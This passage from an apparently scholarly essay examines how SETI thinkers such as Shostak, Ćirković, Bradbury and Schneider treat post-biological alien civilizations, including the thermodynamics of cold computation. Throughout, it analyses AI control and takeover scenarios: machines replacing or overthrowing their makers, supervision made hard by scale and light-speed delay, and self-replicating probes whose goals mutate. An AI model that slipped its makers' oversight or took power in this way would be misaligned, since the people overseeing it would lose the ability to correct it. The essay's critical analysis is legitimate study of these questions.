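Machines are no longer the more likely detection if they are more than about 3,300 times harder to notice than biological aliens. Shostak concedes to BBC News that their messages may be harder to find and decode. In Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*, he compares contacting humans to putting up a sign in his yard for the ants, which wouldn't be interesting. His bet on finding machines weakens as their interest in us falls.

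The radio astronomer Michael Garrett draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same acceleration. In a paper that Cowing (2025) presents in *How Technological Acceleration Shrinks SETI's Narrow Detection Window*, Garrett measures how long a fast-growing civilization stays within reach of human instruments. The astrophysicist Brian Koberlein takes the paper to imply a window of only a decade or two, which would make the chance of detecting anybody almost nil. Shostak and Garrett agree that the biological phase is short but differ over whether we could detect what comes afterwards.

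The idea of a quick transition is still gaining advocates. In September 2026, Portal Vigília's *Avi Loeb propõe trocar SETI por SETAI* reported that the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb wants to replace SETI with "SETAI" because he thinks civilizations may move quickly from biology to AI.

### What becomes of the makers

The 300 years in the calculation end when a species builds a thinking machine. All later time counts as machine time, as if the makers had stopped transmitting that day. But the makers could go on living, transmitting and giving orders for as long as their machines last.

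If biological beings stay in charge for 10,000 years after the first thinking machine arrives, they decide what to transmit for 10,300 years out of 1,000,300, or about 1 percent of the time. If they stay in charge throughout, the figure is 100 percent, even though thinking machines have existed for 99.97 percent of the time and may have done nearly all the thinking. We can't determine from Shostak's dates which of these figures is right, because radio and the first thinking machine arrive in the same years in every case.

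Shostak calls the path from radio in 1900 to computers in 1945 "a hard arc to avoid", but people went on owning both of those inventions. The third step, thinking machines, was still a forecast when he made the argument. The fourth, in which the machines take their inventors' place, has no known example anywhere, so human history can't tell us whether it would follow.

Martin Rees, the British astronomer who co-chaired the symposium behind Shostak's 2017 editorial, makes the argument from time without the fourth step. He writes in Nautilus that a signal would most likely come from a super-complex machine, and that the organic beings at the start of its lineage might still live on their home planet or might have died out long ago. His prediction is the same in either case. When Shostak's paper came out, Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence Among the Stars* (2010) also raised the question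 of whether machines would work side by side with their creators or make them obsolete, and called the answer "by no means obvious".

### Successors, winners and a horse

Shostak gets from invention to replacement mainly through his choice of words, especially "successors", which he used when speaking to BBC News in 2010, at the 2016 conference and in his editorial. A successor can be a usurper or an heir. Because he speaks of "inventing" and "engineering" successors, he seems to mean something deliberate, which would suggest a handover, but people can build a machine deliberately without intending it to replace them. He gives reasons why the machines would be more capable than their makers but doesn't explain why the makers would step aside.

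The editorial also calls the machines "the next intelligent species on Earth". That sounds more like a loss of control, because in natural history one species replaces another without anybody's consent. The publisher's synopsis of Shostak's 2009 book, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, describes biological intelligence as "probably just a precursor" to machine beings. Like "successor", the word "precursor" leaves open whether control is lost.

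According to the Astrobio.net article, artificial minds would "almost inevitably outlast and outperform" the biological ones before them. Their durability and faster improvement are good reasons to expect this, but not to expect them to rule, and Dick's argument has the same gap.

Shostak also describes a "winner take all" contest, in which the first machines dominate the intelligence of the Galaxy because they evolve much faster than biology and can travel. In *Living Machines*, an essay on the prospects for finding company in space, he estimates that machines moving at about 1 percent of the speed of light could spread through the Galaxy in a few tens of millions of years. This would need to happen only rarely. But the losers are the civilizations that arrive later. If the first machines were obedient, like the probes Tipler imagined, their makers would share in the victory.

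Shostak comes closest to explaining how people could lose control of AI when he describes how machines would improve, which he does in two ways. In the Astrobio.net article, an AI directs its own evolution, so its makers have no part in the process after they build the first machine. At the 2016 conference, he described the process as a series of instructions. You tell a thinking machine to invent something better than itself, "and you build that", and then you ask the new machine to do the same. In this version, people give every instruction and do all the building, so they could stop after any round.

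His estimates of the speed also vary. In the 2010 article, he put at most five years between a machine with the intellect of one person and a successor more intelligent than all of humanity. In a later interview, he allowed thirty years. The difference is trivial on a scale of a million years, but it would matter a great deal to people trying to notice and correct a mistake before the next machine was ready.

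When Siduri (2001), in *Interview with Seth Shostak*, looked forward to having a chip in the brain, Shostak compared the idea to putting a six-cylinder engine in a horse. The horse might run faster, but he saw no reason to keep it when one could have a Ferrari. He added that hybrid technologies never last. One person present objected that a successful hybrid stops being called a hybrid, and others offered television as a cross between radio and film. Shostak thought television was just radio, but then conceded that they might be right.

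In 2016 Shostak repeated the comparison with a Maserati instead of a Ferrari, but used it to support a different forecast. Live Science reports that he now expected AI to connect with human bodies for a while, after which people would abandon their "wetware" and go fully digital. That is a merger, whether or not the digital beings would still be the people who began it. The comparison fits this forecast less well than the 2001 one, in which machines replaced humans, because cars replaced horses and horses did not turn into cars.

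Siduri pointed out that "the horse is building the engine". Real horses had no say when people bought cars. The owner decided, and the owner controlled the horse before and the car afterwards. Humanity would have to be both the owner who makes the decision and the horse that is replaced. Shostak's reason, that flesh would hold the machine back, explains why an owner would prefer the car but not why the horse would agree.

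### "If you don't do it, maybe the next guy does it"

In the 2001 interview, Shostak also gives his most explicit account of how machines might come to power. People build a thinking machine and use it to improve itself. They feed it the Library of Congress, and before long they let it run the world, or some part of it. He thinks they would want to give it that role, because if they refused, "maybe the next guy does it", which would be bad for them. "So I suspect this is our future," he concludes, "that the machines will be running the planet."

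This handover happens under pressure from rivals, which gives a reason of the kind that Dick's paper lacks. Each of two hostile states gains if it alone lets machines direct its economy and army, and suffers if only its rival does. Both will then willingly hand over control, even if both would have preferred that neither did, and they end up in a world that no one chose.

This reasoning has a gap. Rivalry gives a state reason to hand authority to a machine only if the machine works for that state. If the machine has its own aims, the first state to hand over authority gains a second rival instead of an advantage over the first. Shostak's motive for the handover therefore requires that the machines be aligned with their makers, or at least that the makers believe they are. Yet he also says that people would become "second-class entities", perhaps pets, which is a strange position for those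 the machines are supposed to serve. Both claims can be true if the makers misjudged the machines or if the machines changed after taking over, but Shostak mentions neither of these alignment failures.

Shostak considers whether the machines would destroy us and is not very worried. He says nobody deliberately kills a goldfish for being less intelligent. This addresses malice, but goldfish also die because an owner forgets to feed them or wants the tank for something else. In Wiener's bottle factory example, the owner is ruined without any malice. Shostak tells his interviewers they can worry about the danger if they want, then moves on to what he calls the real point, that machines could travel between the stars.

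### Yudkowsky on the radio

Little in the 2001 interview suggests that Shostak had followed the debate about dangerous AI. When Siduri said that Bill Joy agreed with him, Shostak seemed surprised, then supposed he was in good company. Joy had published his warning about robotics the year before.

Shostak encountered the subject directly a few years later. He and Molly Bentley host Big Picture Science, the SETI Institute's radio programme, and they recorded an episode at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference about machines overtaking human intelligence. One guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as his organisation was called until 2013. Yudkowsky had already spent years working mainly on how to give AI the right goals, so the subject almost certainly came up when they interviewed him about superhuman machines.

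The programme's description includes the question of whether we can "stop the machines from turning us into protoplasmic peons". In this joke, the machines already want to dominate us and someone has to stop them. Yudkowsky's work was about an earlier stage, when designers still choose what the machines will want. He later used an image from Shostak's field. As Charbonneau notes, he likened building superhuman AI to encountering an advanced alien civilization in his 2023 article calling for a shutdown of AI development.

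So Shostak knew that serious people regarded control as a problem, and very probably knew about alignment. He says little about either in his later case for machine aliens. The 2017 editorial describes machines whose cognitive abilities dwarf ours and that design their own descendants, but it doesn't discuss what those descendants would be designed to do. Such a short piece is weak evidence by itself, but his statements since 2020 follow the same pattern.

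In February 2020, Shostak's show Big Picture Science (2020) broadcast a discussion with two computer scientists, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Mark Hill of the University of Wisconsin. The last part, *Expanding and Restricting AI*, dealt with control as a practical matter for people on Earth, covering the need to build constraints into AI systems, including an "off switch".

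His extraterrestrials never seem to have had the same discussion. In a 2021 opinion piece for *The Guardian*, which Tangermann summarises in *Astronomer*, he predicts that any aliens who reach us will have gone beyond biology. If they land on the White House lawn, he writes, we can hope that they are friendly, and "If not, there's always negotiation." The line is a joke, but it treats a machine's friendliness as a matter of luck for those who meet it, although its designers might have influenced it.

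At about the same time, he told the writer Jaime Green that "the most important thing we're doing in this century is inventing our successors". Green contrasts him with Caleb Scharf, then head of astrobiology at Columbia University, in *The Possibility of Life*, a book excerpted in The Daily Beast as *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?* Green writes that Shostak takes a machine era as a given. Scharf also finds it plausible that machine intelligence outlasts biology, but he sees a machine era as only one possible path.

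More recently, in Modern CTO's *Thinking Bigger About Life & the Universe with Seth Shostak*, he talked for some forty minutes without bringing up machine successors. He was writing about a different approach to SETI, in which software would search telescope images for huge artificial structures. When the host speculated about why aliens might send drones, Shostak replied that such arguments presuppose the aliens' priorities and that "obviously, we have no idea about that". In 2010 he had been more willing to guess, telling BBC News that only matter and energy would interest the machines.

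### Where to point the telescopes

In Shostak's defence, he is giving advice about where to search, which doesn't require explaining how successions happen. He told Abbasi that SETI counts something as intelligent if it can make a signal we can pick up. That definition doesn't depend on whether the sender is peaceful or who gives it orders.

In *Seeking Intelligence Far Beyond Our Own*, Shostak (2012) argues that if technological civilizations last less than a thousand years, searches for signals will probably fail wherever astronomers look. A realistic programme should therefore assume that the senders are much older than we are. The timescale argument suggests that senders of that age are post-biological. Shostak treats long lifetimes as a working assumption that gives a search a reasonable chance of success, and he doesn't claim to know that civilizations last that long.

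Since machines need energy and raw materials, Shostak suggests looking for them near hot young stars, black holes, neutron stars and the centres of galaxies. He adds Bok globules, dense clouds of gas and dust at around −263 °C, where machinery could shed heat efficiently. Astronomers might also watch lines of sight that join two energy-rich places, in the hope of intercepting traffic between machines. He would keep searching Earth-like planets, and in 2010 he asked for only "a few percent of our time" for the new targets. About eight years later he told Popular Science that nobody was making a particular effort to find machines, because nobody quite knew how.

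A plausible guess is enough to justify using a few percent of telescope time. Shostak's advice is also about listening. Whether to transmit, on which he and Schneider disagree, depends much more on what the machines would do with the message. So the defence seems to me largely successful for the conference papers, but less so for his forecasts about people. When he says that machines will run this planet, or that we are engineering our successors, he is no longer telling anyone where to point a telescope, and his audience may think the forecast is as well founded as the advice.

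Even the advice depends partly on who is in charge. Makers who live on a planet and want to supervise their machines have a reason to keep them close, which would put them near the habitable worlds that SETI already searches. The centre of our Galaxy is about 26,000 light years from Earth. If humans sent machines there and later noticed a mistake in their instructions, a correction would take about 26,000 years to arrive, and until then the machines would act on whatever goals they had when they left.

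## Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury: civilizations that are computers or have computers

Dick and Shostak mainly ask what kind of beings extraterrestrials are. Ćirković and Bradbury accept Dick's answer, along with his Intelligence Principle, and ask where such beings would live. They call these beings advanced technological civilizations, or ATCs, and deliberately define the term loosely. An ATC lasts a very long time, can protect itself from natural catastrophes, and values information processing.

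### Why computers do better in the cold

A computer that erases information must give off heat, and physics sets a minimum for how much. Each erased bit costs at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy. Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant ($1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature, in kelvins, of the surroundings that absorb the heat. With an amount of energy $\Delta E$ to spend, the computer can process at most

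$$I_{\max} = \frac{\Delta E}{k_B T \ln 2}$$

bits. One joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre. At room temperature, about 300 K, it pays for

$$\frac{1}{1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{20}\ \text{bits}$$

Far from any galaxy, the only source of heat is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which keeps things at about 2.74 K. At that temperature, the same joule is enough for about $3.8 \times 10^{22}$ bits, 110 times as many. A refrigerator would not produce this gain, because it would draw on the same energy supply, so the computer has to go somewhere that is already cold.

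Nowhere in the Galaxy is quite that cold, since starlight warms everything in it, but the starlight thins out with distance from the centre. More than about 20 kiloparsecs out (65,000 light years), nearly all the stars lie further in, and the Galaxy acts like a single distant lamp of luminosity $L$. A solid body at distance $R$ then warms up until it radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

$$\sigma T^4 \propto \frac{L}{R^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{R}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{I_{\max}}{\Delta E} \propto \sqrt{R}$$

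where $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Doubling the distance buys 41 percent more computation per joule, until the background radiation takes over.

Ćirković and Bradbury also argue that moving outward protects computers from supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which can heat and damage them but hardly matter beyond 15 kiloparsecs. Heavy elements are scarcer there, but Ćirković and Bradbury don't see this as a drawback, because stars waste most of the energy they release in making them. An ATC would rather have the unburnt hydrogen and do the fusion itself. The insides of giant molecular clouds are also cold, at about 10 K, but the clouds form new stars and break up within about a million years. A lack of building material eventually stops the migration, so the likeliest home for an ATC is a ring around the edge of the Galaxy.

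Ćirković and Bradbury offer this "migration hypothesis" as an explanation for the Fermi paradox. They suggest that the civilizations exist but are far away, waste little detectable energy and don't want to talk. They predict that radio searches of nearby stars will keep finding nothing. They would rather look for the infrared glow of huge structures, including around the edges of other spiral galaxies.

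The bound applies to classical computing. Ćirković and Bradbury allow that quantum computers might not be subject to it, though a similar limit might then apply. Classical computers that never erase information could also avoid the bound in principle, which would weaken the case for moving.

### "Being computers" or "having computers"

Ćirković and Bradbury set the question of control aside in one sentence. They write that whether ATCs are best described as "being computers" or "having computers" is "not of key importance for our analysis", and that in either case the wish to optimise computation will be among the ATCs' most important desires. Ćirković repeats the sentence almost word for word in his 2006 book chapter, *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*. Ćirković and Radujkov had shown the same lack of interest in who the beings are in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information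 in the Physical Eschatological Context* (2001), where they wrote about civilizations "either extraterrestrial or posthuman" and declined to distinguish between them.

A civilization that has computers is made up of other beings who own them. A civilization that is computers might consist of uploaded people, or of AI that outlived or overthrew its makers. "Having" computers suggests controlling them, but people can own a machine they can't correct. Neither phrase covers a mixed civilization in which machines rule biological people, since it would be odd to say that those people "have" computers.

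Ćirković and Bradbury don't require a civilization to give up its biology either. They borrow a scheme from the palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach, who divide the history of life into six "megatrajectories", from the origin of life to the appearance of intelligence and technology. Post-biological evolution may be a seventh, which begins when AI at least equals evolved intelligence. It requires only a change from natural selection to an intentional process, in which a society chooses its improvements and passes them on, and need not involve "the complete or partial abandonment" of biological material.

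Ćirković and Bradbury don't say whether the makers or the machines direct this intentional process. If the makers do, becoming post-biological gives them more control over their own development than any species had before.

The migration argument requires neither a loss of control over machines nor a handover to them. Suppose that in one civilization a biological species keeps firm control of its machines, in a second the species has willingly uploaded itself, and in a third the machines have seized power and their makers are extinct. At 300 K, each can process at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits per joule, and each can process up to 110 times more in the cold, so all three have the same reason to move their computers. An astronomer who found a cold computer at the edge of a galaxy could not tell from its temperature which of the three had built it.

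This means the argument needs fewer assumptions than Dick's, which explains the Galaxy's silence by saying that the psychology of biological beings no longer rules. In his chapter, Ćirković also says he thinks that searches for artefacts, unlike searches for messages, don't need to assume that aliens are friendly or want to communicate. He adds that a shell of machinery around a star might outlive its creators, as the pyramids did, so astronomers could find it whether or not anybody was left to control it.

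### Who makes the journey

Ćirković and Bradbury's description of the migration raises the question of control again. They first say that ATCs will move "their computing facilities", which are things a civilization has. They soon add that, if post-biological evolution predominates, "the entire ATC" will tend to migrate. If a civilization is made of software, moving its computers moves the whole civilization. But a biological species has warm bodies that gain nothing from the cold, so it would have to take heated habitats with it or let its computers go alone.

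Whether a civilization is its computers or has them matters here, because moving the computers outward to make them more efficient could end their owners' control. A point 15 kiloparsecs from the Galaxy's centre is at least 23,000 light years from the Sun. If a civilization near the Sun sent its computers that far and stayed behind, its corrections would take at least 23,000 years to reach them, nearly as long as they would take to reach machines at the Galaxy's centre.

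The owners could avoid the choice by sending the computers a much shorter distance. Ćirković and Bradbury give the energy density of starlight near the Sun as $7 \times 10^{-13}$ ergs per cubic centimetre, and that of the background radiation as $4 \times 10^{-13}$. Temperature varies as the fourth root of energy density, so a perfectly black object drifting between the stars in our neighbourhood, and producing little heat itself, would settle at about

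$$2.74 \times \left(\frac{7+4}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 3.5\ \text{K}$$

Cooling from 300 K to 3.5 K multiplies the computation per joule by about 85. Travelling on until no starlight is left would add less than 30 percent, so on this rough estimate most of the gain comes from getting away from one's own star. Ćirković and Bradbury, using models of interstellar dust temperature, find that efficiency rises considerably beyond 10 kiloparsecs, so they would presumably expect more from the long journey.

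Even at a thousand times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a black object would cool to about 9 K, and a joule could power more than thirty times as much computation as at room temperature. Messages would take six days each way, a delay that makers who wanted to supervise their machines could accept. Ćirković and Bradbury start from the suggestion that our descendants may prefer the cold outer Solar System, then extend it to the whole Galaxy.

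They also explain why ATCs don't contact us. They say such civilizations "have little need for conversations with human-level individuals", whose capacity for thought is trillions of times smaller than their own. But if a biological species at roughly our level still owned the computers, the computers would have to converse with human-level individuals to receive instructions. This part of the explanation fits civilizations that are computers much better than civilizations that have them.

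Ćirković and Bradbury also think that territoriality and the drive to expand "lose their relevance" in post-biological evolution, since these traits come from nature. But if a territorial species is still in charge, its instincts remain just as relevant, and it can use its computers to take more territory. The instincts would stop mattering only if the species lost its authority or changed its nature.

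They expect biological ATCs to stay compact too, but for other reasons. They argue that expansion wastes resources and that city-states have been far more common in human history than empires, of which they count no more than two dozen. The comparison with city-states concerns size and doesn't show who governs, since most residents of ancient Athens, which was also compact, had no vote.

In a note, Ćirković and Bradbury give a more interesting reason for a civilization to stay compact. Once it is complex enough, it becomes hard to send an intelligent part of it far away, because signals travel only at the speed of light. They present this as a problem of delay, but it is also a problem of control. A part that cannot consult the whole has to act on its own judgement, and after a few thousand years it may no longer agree with the whole about what to do. A civilization that feared this would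 have a reason to stay together even if it had unlimited energy.

ATCs are also assumed to be stable over astronomical timescales, partly by definition. As with Dick's $L$, machines that killed their makers and then kept computing for a billion years would meet this criterion.

### One aim for every civilization

Ćirković and Bradbury list eight assumptions. Most concern matters such as the laws of physics, the natural origin of life and the slowness of interstellar travel. Assumption 8, which they call their most controversial, is about what civilizations want. They assume that ATCs "will tend to maximize efficiency of information-processing", however different their biology, culture and history may be.

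They defend it by looking at the very long term. Every civilization will eventually reach the limits of physics and cosmology, and an advanced one will foresee them long before then. They think two strategies are then reasonable. A civilization can devote itself to pleasure, which they compare to the Roman Empire, or pursue the greatest accomplishments open to it, which they compare to the Greek Olympics. Either way, it will want the greatest computing capacity and efficiency it can get.

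The defence is better than the bare assumption because it treats efficiency as a means, so it doesn't require civilizations to share a final goal. A civilization that wants simulated pleasures and one that wants to prove theorems both need many bits, and both get more of them at low temperatures. The defence also works equally well whether the pleasures and accomplishments belong to the makers or to the machines.

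But a civilization could live for a billion years in more than two ways. It might want above all to keep its home planet as it is, look after its dead, or live much as its ancestors did. It would need only a limited number of computers for this, and once it had them, it would have no reason to leave home to get more computation per joule. Ćirković and Bradbury could reply that such civilizations are rare, but they would then need evidence about what civilizations want, and they say at the outset that the preferences of ATCs are entirely unknown.

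Taken literally, assumption 8 also counts against control, because supervision uses energy. Suppose the makers run every important calculation on two machines of independent design and compare the results. This halves the useful work per joule. At 2.74 K they would still get about 55 times as much from each joule as an unsupervised computer gets at room temperature, so they have nearly as good a reason to move. But they could double their efficiency by switching off the check, so they are not maximising it. The migration argument only requires civilizations to want much more efficiency than they have. That wish would lead them to give up supervision only if they wanted efficiency above everything else.

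Bradbury had earlier put more weight on choice. In a November 1999 mailing list exchange, *Web-mediated SETI*, someone asked him what selection pressure would shape superintelligences. Bradbury (1999) answered that it depended on their goals, and that since they are conscious entities, "in theory they are free to pick their own goals". He said that they will avoid hazards such as black holes if they want to live as long as the universe allows, and will try to think or build their way into a better universe if they want to escape a doomed one.

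Both examples require a lot of computing, so the post doesn't contradict assumption 8. But the freer the choice is, the harder it is to predict that nearly everybody will make an efficient one. It is also unclear how a mind could choose all its goals freely, since it needs some standard for choosing the first. If people built the mind, they may have supplied that standard, deliberately or by accident.

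In *Fermi's Paradox*, a review of proposed solutions, Ćirković (2009) admits that the migration hypothesis "modestly violates" his own requirement that an explanation not depend on many civilizations independently behaving alike. He says the extent of the violation depends on how universal the wish to optimise resources is. In the same passage, he describes the migrants as most likely "intelligent machines or uploaded minds" and no longer mentions civilizations that merely have computers.

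### Bradbury's Matrioshka brains

Bradbury's own contribution is the Matrioshka brain. It develops an idea of the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star with a shell to capture the light. Bradbury's version has several shells, nested like Russian dolls and all made of computers. In his mailing-list post *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (July 1999), he explains that each shell runs on the waste heat of the warmer one inside it, so the whole structure may use 80 to 90 percent of the star's energy, compared with about 30 percent for a single shell.

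The post estimates that such a brain would have 1,000 trillion to 10,000 trillion times the capacity of the entire human population. At the lower figure, all of humanity working together would need $10^{15}$ seconds, or about 32 million years, to reproduce one second of its thinking. Overseers could check only a sample of its thoughts, as auditors do with a company's accounts. But to check even a useful fraction they would need other machines, which they would then have to trust or supervise in turn. Wiener raised the same worry, on a far smaller scale, about operators who are too slow to notice a mistake.

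A Matrioshka brain could belong to either kind of civilization. Darling mentions in the encyclopedia entry *Matrioshka brain* that it might simulate other universes or house the uploaded minds of beings who were once organic. Its owners could use it as an instrument for simulations, or merge with it by uploading themselves.

When a reader praised his Matrioshka paper, Bradbury (1999) replied in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* that it was more a collection of notes than an organised presentation. He also agreed that making a Matrioshka brain larger brings diminishing returns, because signals take longer to cross it. The same limit applies to the compact civilizations in the later paper.

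In a 2011 paper, Bradbury, Ćirković and the futurist George Dvorsky recommended "Dysonian SETI", a search for the works of advanced civilizations rather than their messages. One of its four strategies, according to Centauri Dreams' *Rethinking SETI's Targets* (2012), is to study "postbiological and artificially super-intelligent evolutionary trajectories". The three also wanted closer contact with computer science, research on artificial life, evolutionary biology and the philosophy of mind. Research on controlling superintelligence would fit well into this programme, because how a superintelligence can develop depends partly on whether its makers can still correct it.

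### New means toward old ends

In a solo paper, *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) develops the idea of compact civilizations by comparing two models. The "empire-state" spreads from star to star and treats every limit as temporary. The "city-state" stays near home, perfects its use of resources and willingly limits its growth. He thinks most advanced civilizations will resemble the city-state, mainly because the biological reasons for expansion disappear when a civilization becomes post-biological.

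His example is the society of uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. They have no genes to pass on and no rival species to crowd out, and they can copy themselves using almost no resources. As in 2006, he thinks it doesn't matter whether a real transition would produce uploads, robots or something else.

A drive that arose through natural selection need not vanish when the selection stops, just as a well-fed cat still hunts. An accurate copy of a human brain would presumably include the person's ambition and love of territory, at least until somebody edited them out. A robot would instead start with whatever drives its designers or training had given it, which might include neither.

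Ćirković mainly criticizes the transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limitations through technology. They expect post-biological beings to keep pursuing Darwinian aims, only faster and on a larger scale. He dismisses this as "just new means toward old ends" and calls the view illogical and untenable.

But an aligned AI can fairly be described as a new means toward old ends. If people want to settle other stars and build machines that reliably do what they want, the machines will settle other stars because they were designed to, even without genes or an instinct to spread. For Ćirković's argument to work, the makers must fail to pass their aims on to the machines, lose those aims when they become machines themselves, or decide they no longer want to expand. He may be right that one of these usually happens, but the machines' lack of biology doesn't show that it does.

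He comes close to the issue twice. He says that we should think hard about what post-biological beings would be like, since "some very early decisions can have long-reaching consequences". The choice of goals for the first powerful machines would be an obvious example, but he doesn't discuss it. Later he suggests measuring a civilization's success by how far it can shape its environment to its wishes, and argues that digital surroundings are best because they "can be infinitely malleable". If those surroundings include minds far more intelligent than the civilization's founders, the founders may find them much harder to shape.

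Ćirković's other arguments against empire depend less on what replaces biology. He argues that interstellar conquest takes a lot of resources, that settlers would ruin alien ecosystems, and that a large army could be turned on its own citizens. The first argument applies equally to obedient and independent machines, since both would need the same resources to travel between stars.

*The Great Silence*, in which Ćirković (2018) aims to establish the strongest possible version of the paradox, seems to start from the opposite picture. In his review, *Milan M. Ćirković*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2018) objects that the book assumes, without justification, that some ancient species would by now have come close to the top of Kardashev's scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they use. A civilization at the top uses the energy of a whole galaxy. In 2008 Ćirković had called that concept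 irrelevant. He need not have changed his mind, because a paradox is strongest when one assumes that civilizations grow, and a solution can then deny that assumption. Wright suggests that nearly complete Dyson shells may be rare for practical reasons, and that we have hardly begun to search.

### AI risk in Ćirković's writing on SETI

Ćirković was unusually well placed to bring SETI and AI alignment together. Capeia's biographical note, *Milan Ćirković*, lists him as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. He and Bostrom also edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which includes Yudkowsky's chapter on AI.

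Ćirković knew some of this literature before he wrote with Bradbury. His 2003 paper, *On the Importance of SETI for Transhumanism*, replies to Bostrom's paper on existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ćirković disputes Bostrom's claims that we are unlikely to meet aliens soon and that finding life on another planet would be bad news. Bostrom's paper also includes a badly programmed superintelligence among the risks. The article with Bradbury thanks Bostrom and cites his *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, but cites it as evidence of the growth of information technology.

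Ćirković does cite *Global Catastrophic Risks* in his later papers on SETI. In *Against the Empire* he cites one chapter, by the economist Bryan Caplan, on the danger of permanent totalitarian government. He argues that an ATC has escaped most dangers but might still suffer from internal strife, tyranny or a slow decline in the quality of its members. He therefore takes seriously the danger that some members of a civilization might rule and oppress the others, but he doesn't include a conflict between a civilization and its machines.

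The 2009 review cites the volume again, this time on AI. To the older fear that civilizations might destroy themselves in nuclear war, Ćirković adds the misuse of biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and geoengineering. "Misuse" suggests people doing harm with a machine that obeys them, whereas Yudkowsky's chapter is mostly about machines that do harm nobody intended. Neither paper discusses his argument. The two dangers would also look different through a telescope, because a war fought with obedient machines might leave a dead planet, while an AI that had killed its makers might go on to build things we could see.

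The review does describe a loss of control, under the heading of deadly probes. Like Saberhagen's Berserkers, these self-reproducing spacecraft destroy young civilizations, perhaps by homing in on their radio signals. Malevolent creators may have designed them for this, or a harmless probe may have developed a fault, a "mutation", and passed it on to its copies. The fault would turn a machine with acceptable goals into one with terrible goals, and nobody could recall it. Ćirković notes that the creators have apparently vanished or gone into hiding.

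Ćirković takes this possibility seriously because one runaway population of probes could silence the whole Galaxy, even if other civilizations didn't make the same mistake. But he prefers another explanation, in which gamma-ray bursts repeatedly set back the evolution of complex life across much of the Galaxy until they became rare enough for intelligence to appear. He prefers it because we understand how such a mechanism might work. That was reasonable in 2009, when astronomers had observed thousands of gamma-ray bursts but no self-reproducing spacecraft.

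## Susan Schneider: the control problem as a reason to fear contact

Schneider based practical advice on the AI risk literature, which Ćirković knew but made little use of when he wrote about aliens. In 2014 NASA and the Library of Congress asked her to speak at a conference on preparing for the discovery of life beyond Earth, after her newspaper article about uploading the brain interested NASA. She told UConn Today that she had not thought about alien minds before. Her talk grew into *Alien Minds*, a chapter in a book that Dick edited. *Alien Minds* cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which also came out in 2014, alongside Dick, Shostak, and Ćirković and Bradbury.

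### The case for superintelligent aliens

Schneider starts from what she calls the "short window observation". Motherboard's *The Dominant Life Form in the Cosmos Is Probably Superintelligent Robots* explained it in 2014 as the idea that a society which can transmit radio signals is probably close to upgrading its own biology. Shostak told the same reporter that computers follow radio within fifty years, and AI follows within another fifty to a hundred. In Nautilus, Schneider allows a few hundred years for the whole transition.

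Shostak's dates don't quite fit Schneider's observation, because they are for when a species might build a thinking machine, whereas she is describing a species that alters itself. Her evidence is the early work on neural implants, including a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. She predicts that people will improve their brains with such devices and eventually switch entirely to synthetic hardware. But a species could have AI 150 years after radio and still take thousands of years to rebuild its own brains, or decide not to.

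The age of alien civilizations matters more to the argument. Earth is younger than most planets, so Schneider calls humans "galactic babies". Shostak supposes that the average civilization uses radio for 10,000 years. Humans have used it for little more than a century, so a signal from a random moment in such a civilization's radio history would have about a 99 percent chance of coming from a civilization older than ours. Schneider expects older civilizations to be vastly smarter than we are, "insofar as they survived their technological maturity". She doesn't say why some might not survive it, but an AI that nobody could control is an obvious reason.

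She also thinks silicon is a better material for thinking than brain tissue. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^9}{200} = 10^7$$

Schneider and Mandik, in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future* (2016), grant that the brain makes up for some of this by doing many things at once, but attention works one step at a time and can handle only about seven items. The skull limits the number of neurons, whereas a computer can fill a building or a city. An AI can also be copied, backed up and modified, and it can survive a journey between stars. Schneider writes in Nautilus that the brain cannot compete.

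Schneider and Mandik question this argument on the grounds that more speed and more operations need not produce a higher kind of intelligence, and that it is unclear how humans could design a mind beyond their own level. In Nautilus, Schneider calls the step from human-level AI to superintelligence "a short leap". Even if she is right, silicon's advantages are in thinking and durability. Like Dick and Shostak, she gives no reason here why the better thinker would end up in charge.

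Schneider's conclusion is more modest than theirs. She told UConn Today that she claims only that the *most advanced* civilizations are likely to be postbiological. She also said that the first alien life we discover will probably be microbes. Her claim would hold even if only the three most advanced of a hundred civilizations had become machines, a case in which Dick's one-in-a-million ratio would be badly wrong.

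Because her claim is this modest, it avoids an objection raised on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities. Ancient Egypt and China were among the longest-lived cultures on Earth, and they showed few signs of moving towards a posthuman stage. The blogger suggests that the last five hundred years of Western invention may be an anomaly, and that alien civilizations may resemble Ancient Egypt, having lived comfortably for millions of years without electricity. Schneider can accept that any number of such civilizations exist, since they wouldn't be the most advanced.

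### Minds that enhance themselves

In *Alien Minds*, Schneider equates postbiological civilizations with "forms of artificial intelligence". Her wider definition in Nautilus would also cover a person who became superintelligent by using nanotechnology to improve the columns of neurons in their brain, and even an enormous computer made of living tissue, modeled on the Cylon Raider, a living fighter craft in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*.

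Schneider and Mandik describe how a person might get there. In 2025 you buy an internet connection for your retina and extra circuits for your memory. By 2060, after many small improvements, you are no longer clearly human. By 2250 your mind runs on silicon, and only your origin distinguishes you from an AI that somebody designed from scratch. (Whether you would still be the same person is a separate question, on which Schneider has doubts.)

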